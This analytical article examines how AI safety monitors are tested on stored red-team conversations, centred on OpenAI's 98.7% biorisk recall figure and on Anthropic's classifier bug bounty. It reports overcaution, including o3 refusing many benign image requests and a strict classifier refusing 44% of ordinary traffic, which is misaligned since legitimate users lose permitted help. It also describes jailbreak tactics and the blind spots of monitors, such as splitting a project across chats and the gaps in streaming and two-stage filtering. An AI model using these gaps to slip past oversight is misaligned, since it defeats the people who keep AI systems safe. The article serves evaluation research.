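# Measuring safety classifiers against red-team conversations: what simulated blocking tests can and cannot show

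## The 98.7% figure and the terms needed to read it

Companies that offer large AI models to the public often run a monitor alongside the main model. The monitor is a separate classifier or reasoning model that reads a conversation and can block a response. To estimate how well a monitor works, a developer can run it over stored conversations that red-teamers (people with permission to make a system produce what it should not) have marked as unsafe, and count how many it would have blocked. This simulated blocking test does not require anyone to attack a running product, and the developer can repeat it whenever the monitor changes.

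The best-known result of this kind, 98.7%, comes from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests of a model. In the safeguards section, OpenAI (2025) describes a red-teaming campaign on biorisk, the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The red-teamers worked for roughly a thousand hours and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated its blocking logic, the rules that turn a monitor's scores into an action, on these conversations and found 4 misses. OpenAI reports the resulting 305 of 309, or 98.7%, as the monitor's recall on a "challenging set".

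OpenAI notes that the test does not simulate adaptive attackers, who try something else after a block, and says it relies on additional human monitoring to address them. Two months later, in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said that "99% or even one in 100,000" would not be good enough for systems that detect harmful use. He wanted near perfection, with human monitoring and enforcement to catch whatever the automated systems miss. His warning concerned more capable future models rather than o3, but 98.7% is slightly below the lower of the two figures he rejected.

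The web edition of the card on OpenAI's deployment safety site is wrongly dated "Published March 1, 2024", which would make it OpenAI (2024). The PDF and the landing page where OpenAI (2025) presents the card are both dated 16 April 2025. The web edition also has a section on the models' chains of thought that OpenAI added in April 2026, and a notice that the system is no longer in production. The 98.7% therefore describes a retired product, although how OpenAI arrived at it is still worth understanding.

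### Where the monitor sits

A dangerous answer can fail to reach the user for two separate reasons. The first is that the main model declines to write it, which is called a refusal. Developers train models to refuse. In the launch post for the two models, OpenAI (2025) reports that it rebuilt its safety training data and added new refusal prompts on biological threats, malware and jailbreaks (inputs that get a system to give what its safeguards should withhold).

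The other reason is a block by the monitor. The monitor is trained separately and doesn't change how the main model behaves. If a jailbreak gets past the main model's training, the main model will write the dangerous answer, and the monitor is meant to keep it from reaching the user. According to the launch post, the monitor for o3 and o4-mini is itself a language model that works from human-written safety specifications. It reasons about whether a conversation breaks a stated policy, whereas an ordinary classifier would score the text directly.

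The card's only information about how the monitor is deployed is that it resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o image generation and "can block model responses". Later documents describe OpenAI's monitoring in more detail, but for other products. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) briefly describes an internal monitor called Safety Reasoner. Reasoning over every piece of content takes too much time and computing power, so smaller and faster classifiers choose what Safety Reasoner examines. In some circumstances it also runs asynchronously, so the user does not wait for its verdict, but OpenAI can still intervene if the verdict is bad. OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a monitor with two checkpoints, one for the text and images that go into the picture generator and one for the finished picture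 before the user sees it.

These arrangements differ in what the user sees before a block, and the o3 and o4-mini system card does not specify which one the 98.7% figure is based on.

The monitor was one of several measures against misuse. OpenAI also lists filtering harmful material from the training data, the refusal training just described, and new classifiers, then in development, to support account-level enforcement. Account-level enforcement means reviewing, restricting or banning a user on the evidence of several requests. The 98.7% figure covers only the monitor. For example, someone who got one of the four missed conversations past the monitor might still have been banned later, but the test could not measure that.

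### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Every conversation that a monitor examines is either unsafe or harmless, and the monitor either blocks it or lets it through. That makes four cells. With the numbers that OpenAI published, the table looks like this:

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe conversation** | 305 | 4 (misses) |
| **Harmless conversation** | no figure | no figure |

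Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor catches, so it uses only the top row: 305 / (305 + 4) = 98.7%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor blocks, and it uses only the bottom row. Precision is the share of blocked cases that are unsafe, so it uses the left column, which has one cell from each row.

OpenAI's test fills only the top row because every conversation in the set is unsafe, and this limits what the figure can mean. A program that blocked every conversation, including harmless ones, would score 309 out of 309 on the same set and beat OpenAI's monitor. Recall becomes informative when it is reported with a false positive rate, because a developer who lowers the score at which the monitor blocks will catch more unsafe conversations but also stop more harmless ones.

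Precision, unlike recall and the false positive rate, depends on how rare unsafe conversations are. Suppose OpenAI had added 10,000 harmless conversations to the 309 and the monitor had blocked 100 of them. The false positive rate would be 1%, and precision would be 305 / 405, about 75%. With a million harmless conversations and the same false positive rate, the monitor would block 10,000 of them, and precision would drop to 305 / 10,305, about 3%. Recall would be 98.7% in both cases. A developer therefore cannot take a monitor's precision in real use directly from a test set whose mix of safe and unsafe conversations differs from real traffic.

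OpenAI does publish scores that draw on both rows for other monitors and other subjects. The gpt-oss-safeguard report gives F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and it falls when either is poor. Safety Reasoner scores 81.3% on ToxicChat, a public benchmark of user queries to a chatbot. On an internal test that counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels for several policies at once, the same monitor scores 52.2%, the best result of the six models compared. Neither number measures performance on biorisk in April 2025, but they are a reason not to read 98.7% as a general grade for reasoning monitors, since a capable monitor can score in the nineties, the eighties or the fifties depending on what the tester counts.

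### Four quantities that all pass for a refusal rate

Journalists, and sometimes developers, use "refusal rate" for at least four different things. The easiest way to tell them apart is with a made-up day of traffic.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. The main model declines 80 of the dangerous requests and 45 of the harmless ones. It answers the other 20 dangerous requests with unsafe material. The monitor checks the 875 answers that remain and blocks 15 of the 20 unsafe answers and 9 of the harmless ones.

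- The model's refusals come to 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%.
- The monitor's blocks come to 24 out of 1,000, or 2.4%.
- The monitor's recall on unsafe cases is 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- Of the 100 dangerous requests, 95 ended without an unsafe answer reaching the user, so the share of final outputs that are not unsafe is 95%.

All four numbers describe the same system on the same day. The first two mostly reflect what people happened to ask. The third is the kind of number OpenAI reported for biorisk. A worried outsider would probably want the last, which depends on both the main model and the monitor. Here it looks respectable because the main model is fairly careful, even though the monitor is mediocre.

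OpenAI calls the fourth quantity "not_unsafe", a check that the output does not violate OpenAI's policies. A refusal passes, as does a harmless answer or a confused one that contains nothing dangerous. In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI reports not_unsafe scores of 0.92 for o3 and 0.90 for o4-mini on its harder set of requests for disallowed content, and 1 and 0.99 on jailbreaks collected by human red-teamers. These tests cover subjects such as harassment, sexual content and self-harm, with no separate score for biorisk, so comparing 0.92 with 98.7% means comparing different subjects as well as different quantities.

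The card's wording could lead a reader to think every figure in it is a refusal rate. OpenAI lists the not_unsafe scores under the heading "refusal evaluation". In a footnote on one category with only 30 prompts, where o4-mini scored 0.93, it explains that the model "correctly refused on 28", which treats passing the check and refusing as the same thing. For image generation, it combines the model's refusals and the system's other safeguards into one score and titles the table "Image generation refusals".

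The distinction can also favour OpenAI. On a set of long-form questions about making biological threats, OpenAI found that the release versions of both models consistently refused every operational planning step, while helpful-only versions (trained to respond even to unsafe requests, and kept for internal testing) answered. If the release versions refused as consistently in ordinary use, the monitor would have had to handle only the requests they didn't refuse, and the two safeguards together would have stopped a larger share of dangerous requests than the monitor's recall suggests. OpenAI did not publish a combined figure for biorisk, so the size of the difference is unknown.

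### How the figure changed in the retelling

In a simulation, OpenAI's monitor would have blocked 305 of 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe, though the versions of this result that circulated left out some of that detail.

OpenAI was the first to describe the result less precisely. Its launch post, published the same day as the card, said the monitor had "successfully flagged ~99% of conversations in our human red‑teaming campaign". The rounding is harmless, but the post left out the words "flagged as unsafe", so its claim literally covers every conversation in the campaign. OpenAI clearly did not mean this. A thousand hours of red-teaming presumably produced many conversations in which nothing dangerous happened, and a monitor that flagged 99% of those too would be of little use. The same paragraph of the post introduces the monitor as a way to flag "dangerous prompts",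 and most of the coverage went on to count prompts rather than conversations.

A day later Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*, wrote on the technology site Dataconomy that "the models declined to respond to risky prompts 98.7% of the time". This describes the monitor's blocks as refusals by the models, which credits the wrong safeguard. Nerds Chalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* has almost the same clause and credits TechCrunch, so both articles may well have drawn on TechCrunch. Nerds Chalk also makes the strongest claim, that the monitor "blocks 98.7% of biorisk-related prompts". CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* correctly credits the monitor with the blocking, but it also calls the 309 conversations "risky prompts".

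The Nerds Chalk claim differs from OpenAI's mainly in its denominator. Biorisk-related prompts include any question about dangerous biology, such as a nursing student's about anthrax symptoms, a novelist's about quarantine, or a virologist's about her own laboratory. Most of them are legitimate, so a monitor that blocked 98.7% of them would have a very high false positive rate, and OpenAI would have had to switch it off.

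Even with "unsafe" restored, the sentence would overstate the result. A particular group of red-teamers produced the 309 conversations and chose to flag them, and nobody has shown that these resemble what malicious users would type. With only 309 conversations, one or two more misses would visibly change the percentage. The sentence also refers to prompts, but the test counted conversations, each of which may contain many prompts. Finally, the present-tense "blocks" suggests a running service, whereas OpenAI replayed stored text.

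To their credit, all three articles kept the card's more memorable caveat, about users who try again after a block, but they left out the narrower point that OpenAI had measured recall on a selected set.

### What OpenAI had to report, and what it left out

OpenAI's own rules did not require it to publish a full account of the monitor. Those rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sort dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before OpenAI deploys such a model, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in all three areas that the framework tracks. OpenAI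 notes in the card that they therefore did not trigger a Safeguards Report, the formal document on whether protections suffice.

OpenAI wrote in the same card that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningful help to novices, and that it expected models to cross that threshold soon. The monitor looks like an early deployment of a safeguard the company expected to need. That is a reason to welcome the disclosure, but also a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because by OpenAI's own classification the release did not depend on the monitor working.

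The result takes up one short paragraph of the card, and three of the gaps in it affect how to read 98.7%.

OpenAI does not say whether the monitor was running during the campaign, but a recall of 98.7% fits better with a monitor that was off or only recording. If the monitor had been blocking answers, the unsafe answers the red-teamers saw would have been mostly ones it had missed, and the same monitor should have scored badly when replayed on them later. A blocking monitor could still have reached 98.7% if the red-teamers also flagged blocked conversations. If the monitor was off, the red-teamers only had to get around the main model's refusals and had no chance to learn how to evade the monitor, so a set that was "challenging" for the model may have been rather easy for the monitor.

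The card also does not say whether the 309 conversations, or others from the same campaign, were used to train the monitor. Gülen wrote that the red-teamers' hours went into developing it, and Nerds Chalk wrote that they helped to "train the system". The card supports neither claim and describes the campaign only as a test. If they were right, the 98.7% would partly reflect memory, because a model usually does better on examples it has learned from than on new ones. Developers commonly keep test cases out of training to avoid this, and OpenAI may have done so here. The card describes a set of 350 virology questions as "fully held-out", but does not use those words for the red-teaming conversations.

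The bottom row of the table, the monitor's false positive rate, is empty. The card's image generation results give some idea of what a reader can miss without it. OpenAI tested the full set of safeguards for image generation on adversarial prompts that people had selected. With GPT-4o making the refusals, 96% of outputs were not unsafe, and the system complied with 86% of benign requests. With o3, those figures were 98% and 55%. OpenAI describes the models as performing "at parity", which is fair for the first figure but hard to reconcile with the second. The drop probably comes from o3's own refusals, since OpenAI says it used the same safeguards around both models, and it has no direct bearing on the biorisk monitor. But a reader who had seen only the 96% and the 98% would have thought o3 was the better system, without knowing that it refused nearly half of the benign requests.

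## How a set of flagged unsafe conversations is built

A recall figure depends on the test conversations as much as on the monitor. To collect those conversations, a developer recruits people to attack a system, gives them a task, decides which safeguards they will face, and then sorts the conversations they submit. Each step excludes some conversations, seldom at random, so recall on the rest can be higher or lower than it would be on conversations from real attackers. OpenAI published very little about how it collected its 309 conversations, so other, better-documented red-teaming campaigns are the best guide to what may have happened.

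### Who attacks, and for what reward

For its biorisk campaign on ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, OpenAI worked with 16 experienced red-teamers who all had doctorates relevant to biosafety (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited more widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they report. The bounty drew 800 applications, and Anthropic had one of its models grade applicants for effort, skill and ethics, then invited 405 people. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours to attack an Italian language model.

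These groups will produce different conversations. A biologist can word a dangerous question the way a colleague would, which makes it hard to distinguish from legitimate work. A student with two hours is more likely to paste in a prompt already circulating online, which the monitor's developer has probably seen. Other things being equal, a monitor should have lower recall on the biologist's conversations. People who want to build a weapon are presumably absent from all three groups, and it is hard to say whether their absence raises or lowers the measured recall.

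The task given to red-teamers also affects what ends up in the flagged set. OpenAI asked its red-teamers to score as highly as they could on a marking scheme for a biological threat. Anthropic set ten questions and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the attacker got answered. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from a helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited Anthropic's marking scheme. Attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain the right terms. Many of these answers would have been of little practical use. If a developer put them in a flagged set, a monitor that sensibly let them through would score lower on recall.

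The students in Rome had no reason to continue once an attack had worked, and most moved on to the next task, so their collection has few conversations in which someone keeps pressing for more. Long, gradual conversations are probably harder to judge, and if so, having so few of them raises measured recall.

### The safeguards that the attackers faced

The largest selection effect probably comes from whether the monitor was on during the campaign. It was probably off for the 309 conversations, so the red-teamers had no reason to disguise an answer once the main model had produced it. Such conversations may contain dangerous material in plain language, which a monitor can catch fairly easily.

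If the monitor is on while attackers work, the successful conversations they submit are the ones it missed. Suppose attackers get 1,000 unsafe answers out of a model and the monitor blocks 900 of them. The developer makes a test set from the other 100. The monitor's recall is 0% on this set, although it is 90% across all 1,000. The developer then trains a second version, which catches 895 of the original 900 and 60 of the 100. Its recall is 95.5% overall but 60% on the test set. Someone who saw only the old version's 90% and the new version's 60% would conclude that the monitor had got worse.

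A set like this is built to be hard, but only for the monitor whose misses went into it and for others that make similar mistakes. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Lost in Localization* to build part of a public test for content filters in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. One language model wrote prompts to fool five existing filters while another studied the filters' verdicts, and the team kept prompts that a filter had misjudged. These make up 293 of the 1,341 Singlish examples. The team then compared 13 systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's filters, which were among the five and so start at a disadvantage to filters that were not.

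Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic replayed a sample of prompts from the bug bounty against improved classifiers, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the system the red-teamers had been working on. They warn that this result may not be fully representative, because nobody had targeted the new classifiers. The same warning would apply to the 98.7% if the monitor was off.

### From a flag to a test case

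An unsafe conversation enters the set only if the red-teamer notices that it is unsafe. Unsafe conversations that nobody flags are probably subtler than average, so a monitor is more likely to miss them too. Suppose the o3 and o4-mini campaign produced 20 of these, and the monitor would have caught half. Its recall on all the unsafe conversations would then be 315 out of 329, or 95.7%, compared with 305 out of 309, or 98.7%, on the flagged ones.

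Expert review removes more conversations. In the ChatGPT agent campaign, red-teamers submitted 110 conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had seemed too cautious. Only 16 of the 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. A developer could build a flagged set from the 110 or from the 16, and recall would probably differ. The 16 contain the most serious material, which ought to be easier to recognise, but they had also got past an early version of the protections.

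OpenAI dealt with each of the 16 before launch, either by fixing the weakness or by deciding after manual review that the content was allowed. That is sensible for a launch, but it would bias a recall figure if reviewers rechecked only the misses. Each miss they reclassified as harmless would leave the set and raise recall, while harmless conversations that the monitor had blocked would stay in the set and count as successes.

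A submission could also contain several conversations that were unsafe only when taken together. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. If the developer counts each one as an unsafe case, recall drops. Leaving them out avoids that drop, but then the test doesn't cover people who spread a project over many chats.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Attackers often resend an attack with small changes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sorokoletova and colleagues kept only the longest and most refined version of each such attack. They also dropped tasks that did not fit their list of hazards, and the two steps together cut 1,364 conversations to 597. If duplicates were left in, an attack tried forty times would count forty times, which would raise recall if the monitor catches it and lower recall if not.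 Dropping tasks outside the list of hazards more clearly favours the monitor, since it removes harms for which the monitor may have no category.

Duplicates are a known problem in public collections. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. One said that a popular dataset with over 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings. Another interviewee had used existing classifiers to decide which conversations to keep. This saves much labour, but it removes the conversations that existing classifiers miss, and a new monitor of a similar kind would probably miss many of the same ones.

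OpenAI reports 309 conversations in its o3 and o4-mini test but doesn't say how many distinct attacks produced them. If a few successful attacks account for most of the conversations, the test is narrower than it looks and the percentage is less certain.

### Who decides what is unsafe

It is often hard to decide whether an answer about biology is unsafe. The ChatGPT agent monitor has to catch help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use, as well as "high risk dual use" biology, meaning help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent. General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work count as low risk. OpenAI notes that the high-risk category can include work on vaccines, so an answer can be high risk even when its purpose is good. The label depends on how much the answer helps, and biologists can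 disagree about that. For example, one may consider a step textbook knowledge that another would expect a beginner to get wrong.

OpenAI had biology experts label every case in the monitor's test set by hand and calibrate their labels against one another. It does not report how often the experts agreed before calibrating. It also acknowledges that its policy boundaries may conflict with expert assessments, because experts do not fully agree on dual-use technologies.

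Other fields give some idea of how much disagreement to expect. Chua and colleagues tested six language models as labellers on 50 examples labelled by six people fluent in Singlish. The three best models then labelled the whole set by majority vote. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was between 0.68 and 0.72. Researchers usually call that substantial, but it still leaves a fair number of disputed cases, even on subjects such as insults and hate speech, which do not require doctoral-level expertise to judge.

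Sorokoletova and colleagues compared manual labels with those from Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, and found 77% agreement for a small version and 70% for a larger one. Part of the disagreement arises because the organisers labelled each conversation by whether the attack had worked, whereas Llama Guard classified every turn, and a single unsafe answer made the whole conversation count as unsafe. The same problem affects any comparison between a monitor's labels for single messages and red-teamers' flags on whole conversations.

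Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, some of whom were unsure how to label an answer that complies with a dangerous request but gets the science wrong. That decision takes a specialist, but none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Most were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about public datasets than about companies that hire biologists.

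Wrong labels matter most when recall is close to 100%. Let *e* be the share of the flagged set that is in fact harmless, *r* the monitor's recall on the truly unsafe cases, and *f* the share of the mislabelled harmless cases that it blocks. Then:

measured recall = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *f*

If 5% of the flagged conversations are harmless, a perfect monitor (*r* = 1, *f* = 0) scores 95%. In a set of 309, about 15 conversations would be harmless, and a monitor with perfect recall would have to wrongly block 11 of them to reach 305. So a score of 98.7% suggests either that very few of the labels were wrong, perhaps because the red-teamers flagged only blatant cases, or that the monitor also blocks most of the harmless conversations that look dangerous to a person, in which case part of the score comes from false alarms.

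The miss rate is just as sensitive to labeling errors. If two of OpenAI's four missed conversations turned out to be harmless, the rate would roughly halve, from 4 in 309 to 2 in 307. The difference between catch rates of 98.7% and, say, 99.3% means little unless we know who checked the labels.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

Red-team conversations are expensive, so a developer will want to use them both to train the monitor and to test it. Using the same conversation for both is called leakage. The usual precaution is to split the data, with perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing.

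A random split does not protect well against leakage when conversations come in related groups. Suppose a red-teamer uses the same trick in three conversations, and the developer randomly assigns each conversation to training with 80% probability and to test otherwise. If one of the three ends up in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. With ten conversations it is almost certain. The monitor then only has to recognise a trick from its training data, so the test measures recall on new conversations by the same people using the same methods.

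The developer can instead put all of one red-teamer's conversations on the same side of the split. This better shows how well the monitor will work on a new person's conversations, although some tricks will still appear on both sides because red-teamers share methods and read the same forums. Splitting by attack family is stricter because it tests the monitor on a kind of attack that was not in its training data, which will usually give lower recall. It also requires deciding what counts as a family. Sorokoletova and colleagues use a scheme of 50 techniques in seven families. Many attacks combine several techniques, so a clean split would mean discarding some conversations.

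Anthropic's researchers trained their classifiers on synthetic conversations, which they multiplied by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise transforming the text. To test the classifiers on unfamiliar attacks, they built 5,681 jailbreak attempts from attack components and transformations that they had held out of training. The classifier that reads the model's output did better on these held-out attempts than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that the attempts were new only to the classifier that reads the user's input, because the answers they produced could still resemble answers in the training data. They also suspect that some of the new attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

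Leakage can also happen through the threshold, the score above which a monitor blocks. Anthropic chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives on other data within fixed limits. The held-out attempts were a subset of that dataset. If they were used to choose the thresholds, the result is too favourable, though probably only slightly, because two thresholds can hold far less information than a trained model. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a separate, faster classifier to pick out conversations about biology, and set its threshold to reach a recall of at least 0.95. The reported recall of 0.960 in the system card is largely the result of that setting.

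A monitor's past misses are especially likely to end up in both its training data and its test set. When someone finds a weakness in ChatGPT agent after release, OpenAI's procedure may include fixing the automated systems and updating the safety evaluations. If an attack is added to the training data and then to the test, catching it in the test shows only that the fix worked. OpenAI does not say whether it had trained the ChatGPT agent monitor on the misses that went into the monitor's test set.

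### Why 98.7%, 95% and 83.8% cannot be ranked

OpenAI deliberately made the ChatGPT agent set difficult by including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. On this set the monitor had a recall of 0.838, a precision of 0.647 and an F1 of 0.730. For every 100 unsafe cases, it caught 84 and missed 16, and it also blocked about 46 harmless cases. The precision would not carry over to ordinary use, but this set does at least include harmless cases. A different expert might have agreed with the monitor on some of the 16 misses.

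Anthropic's 5,681 attempts all sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model, because an attack that would fail without safeguards can't be used to measure them. Only about 16% of the replayed bug-bounty prompts worked on a helpful-only model, probably because attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. With the original classifiers in place, 0.5% worked. The safeguards therefore stopped about 97% of the attacks that could have succeeded. Including the attacks that would have failed anyway would raise that figure to 99.5%.

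With this filter, Anthropic's system stopped about 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the main model alone. Both figures are close to the share of final outputs that were "not unsafe", because an attempt also counts as stopped if the main model refuses or gives an answer too thin to satisfy an automated grader. The 86% of attempts that succeeded against the main model alone can be used to estimate the classifiers' rough recall. If about 5% still succeeded with the classifiers in place, the classifiers stopped 81 out of every 86, or 94%.

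| | o3 and o4-mini monitor | ChatGPT agent monitor | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported figure** | 98.7% | 83.8% | about 95% |
| **What it measures** | recall of the monitor | recall of the monitor | attempts stopped by the main model and classifiers together |
| **Subject** | biological threats | biological threats | chemical weapons |
| **Unsafe cases** | conversations that red-teamers flagged | earlier misses and borderline cases | new combinations of attack methods, aimed at ten questions |
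| **Who judged them** | red-teamers | biology experts | language models |
| **Result on harmless cases** | no figure | precision of 64.7% on the same set | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in real traffic |

Even without the differences in subject and measure, the mix of easy and hard cases could account for the whole spread. A monitor that catches 99.5% of blatant cases and 75% of disguised or borderline ones would have a recall of 98.8% on a set where 97% of the cases are blatant, 95.1% where 82% are, and 83.8% where 36% are. These are almost exactly the three published figures.

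To find out which real monitor is best, someone would have to run them all on the same conversations, with the same labels and the same limit on false positives. The choice of conversations would still matter, because a set built from one monitor's misses would favour the others.

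## How blocking is simulated on stored conversations

To calculate recall from a flagged set of conversations, a developer has to work out what the monitor would have done to each one if it had been running at the time. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says only that it "simulated our blocking logic". OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card gives more detail about a later system, which scans the user's messages, the calls to external tools and the final output at every turn.

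1. Take one conversation from the flagged set and start at its first turn.
2. Give the monitor everything up to and including the user's message in that turn, and record its score.
3. If the main model called any tools, such as a browser, add each call and score again.
4. Add the main model's answer and score it, either whole or piece by piece in the order the user would have received it.
5. As soon as a score exceeds the threshold, record the turn and the text that triggered the block, count the conversation as caught, and stop.
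6. If no score exceeds the threshold, go on to the next turn. If no turns remain, count the conversation as a miss.

Running the monitor once on the finished conversation would probably make recall too high, though it would be quicker. The monitor would classify the second turn with the fifth already in its input, which can't happen in a running product.

Some monitors assign categories instead of scores. The reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent assigns each response to a category of biological threat, or to none, so its threshold is in effect a list of categories to block. A reasoning model can also reach different verdicts on the same text when run twice. The o3 test found only 4 misses in 309 conversations, so a second run could plausibly have found 3 or 6 misses.

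### When a block counts as a catch

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that may talk about its ginger biscuits but must not give away the recipe. The monitor blocks anything that scores above 0.80. A tester replays a stored conversation in which a customer got the whole recipe in five turns:

| Turn | What the answer reveals | Score of the user's message | Score of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the year the bakery opened | 0.02 | 0.03 |
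| 2 | the names of the spices | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | the weight of every ingredient | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | the baking time and temperature | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | the full recipe on one card | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The first block comes at turn 4, when the monitor reads the answer. If any block counts as a catch, the monitor caught this conversation. If the block has to come before the harmful content appears, the result depends on what the bakery considers harmful. A customer who knows the weight of every ingredient can probably guess the oven temperature, so the bakery might decide that the secret was out at turn 3 and count the conversation as a miss. If it thinks the weights are useless without the baking time, the block came just in time. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would move the block to the answer in turn 3, which would count as a catch in either case, but would also block more customers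 with innocent questions.

To apply the stricter rule, someone has to mark where the harm begins in every conversation, which red-teamers don't do when they flag whole conversations. OpenAI does not state which rule it used for o3 and o4-mini, but since its red-teamers flagged conversations, the looser one seems more likely. If, for example, 30 of the 305 catches came after the first harmful passage, recall would drop from 98.7% (305 out of 309) under the looser rule to 89% (275 out of 309) under the stricter one.

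The looser rule can also make a monitor look better than it is in other ways. If an oversensitive monitor had blocked turn 1, on the history of the bakery, the tester would have recorded a catch even though the block was a false alarm. Long conversations also raise the measured recall, because each turn gives the monitor another chance to block. A poor monitor that blocks each answer with 30% probability, independently of the others, would block at least one answer in 97% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Scores within a real conversation are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a monitor can still have high recall per conversation and only modest recall per answer.

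Timing also matters within a single answer. Chatbots usually stream their answers, which means the user sees the text as the model writes it. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built for Anthropic therefore gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. If *s*ₜ is the score after token *t* and *τ* is the threshold, the system stops the stream at

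*t*\* = the first *t* for which *s*ₜ > *τ*

Once the system blocks an answer, it can't reverse that decision, even if the next sentence would have shown the answer to be harmless. It therefore blocks any answer whose score exceeds the threshold at any point, even if the final score is below it. A tester who scores only finished answers can get a different result from the running system, and won't learn how much the user had read before the block.

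In a follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Sharma and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" because some answers looked innocent without the question that produced them. The new classifier first reads the user's prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens together with the prompt. A tester replaying stored conversations therefore has to give the monitor exactly the context it would have had in the product. The test would underrate a monitor given less context and overrate one given more.

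### Old transcripts, old prompts and live attackers

Developers can reuse red-teamers' work in several ways, and readers of system cards can easily take one for another. They differ in how much of the conversation is new:

| Test | User's messages | Model's answers | What the user does after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring a stored transcript** | old | old | unknown |
| **Re-sending stored prompts** | old | new | unknown |
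| **Live test** | new | new | observed |

Scoring a stored transcript, as OpenAI did for o3 and o4-mini, tests the monitor separately from the main model. The main model's answers stay fixed, including any that a newer version would refuse to write.

When a developer re-sends stored prompts to a new system, the main model writes fresh answers, the monitor acts on them, and the tester grades the output, so the result measures the main model and the monitor together. Sharma and colleagues ran this kind of test on a random 10% of the bug-bounty queries. The success rate was 16% against the helpful-only model. Safety training alone lowered it to about 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier to complete the system lowered it to 0.5%.

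Safety training made little difference here, while the input classifier removed about 12 of the remaining 14 percentage points. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the last 2%. Because it was tested only on that 2%, these results don't show how much it would have stopped alone.

Sharma and colleagues calculated the 0.5% from a sample of everything the participants had submitted, which presumably includes many experiments that participants soon abandoned, so it does not measure a determined attacker's chance of getting through. The red-teamers also faced classifiers so strict that they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for Anthropic to use that system in a product.

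The improved classifiers stopped even more of the same sample and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This may be progress on both counts, but Sharma and colleagues' warning about untargeted classifiers applies here because the participants had spent thousands of hours on the old system and none on the new one.

Re-sending prompts works badly for long conversations. Suppose the bakery tries the five old messages on a new chatbot, and the chatbot declines to name the spices at turn 2. The next stored message, a question about how much of each spice to use, no longer makes sense. The attack will probably fail, although a real customer would have rephrased the question. A tester could have a language model write suitable follow-up messages, but the test then starts to become a live test.

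In a live test, the attacker sees the block and decides how to respond. Anthropic's participants also knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted. In its caveat about adaptive attackers, OpenAI acknowledges that its o3 and o4-mini test included nothing like this.

A developer can also run a monitor on current traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call shadow deployment. In their follow-up paper, Sharma and colleagues found that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in this mode. Shadow deployment has a clear advantage over a stored set because the conversations are new and the users are real. But no user experiences a block, so it can't show how people respond to one either.

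### Monitors with two stages

ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor, like OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, examines only content passed on by a classifier that uses less compute. In ChatGPT agent, this "topical classifier" passes on content about biology, and the monitor then determines whether the user may see it.

OpenAI reports a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for the topical classifier, so about a quarter of what it passes on is not about biology. Passing on this content uses extra computing time but does not block anyone, because the reasoning monitor must also flag the content. The classifier's misses are more serious, because the 4% of biology content it fails to flag never reaches the reasoning monitor.

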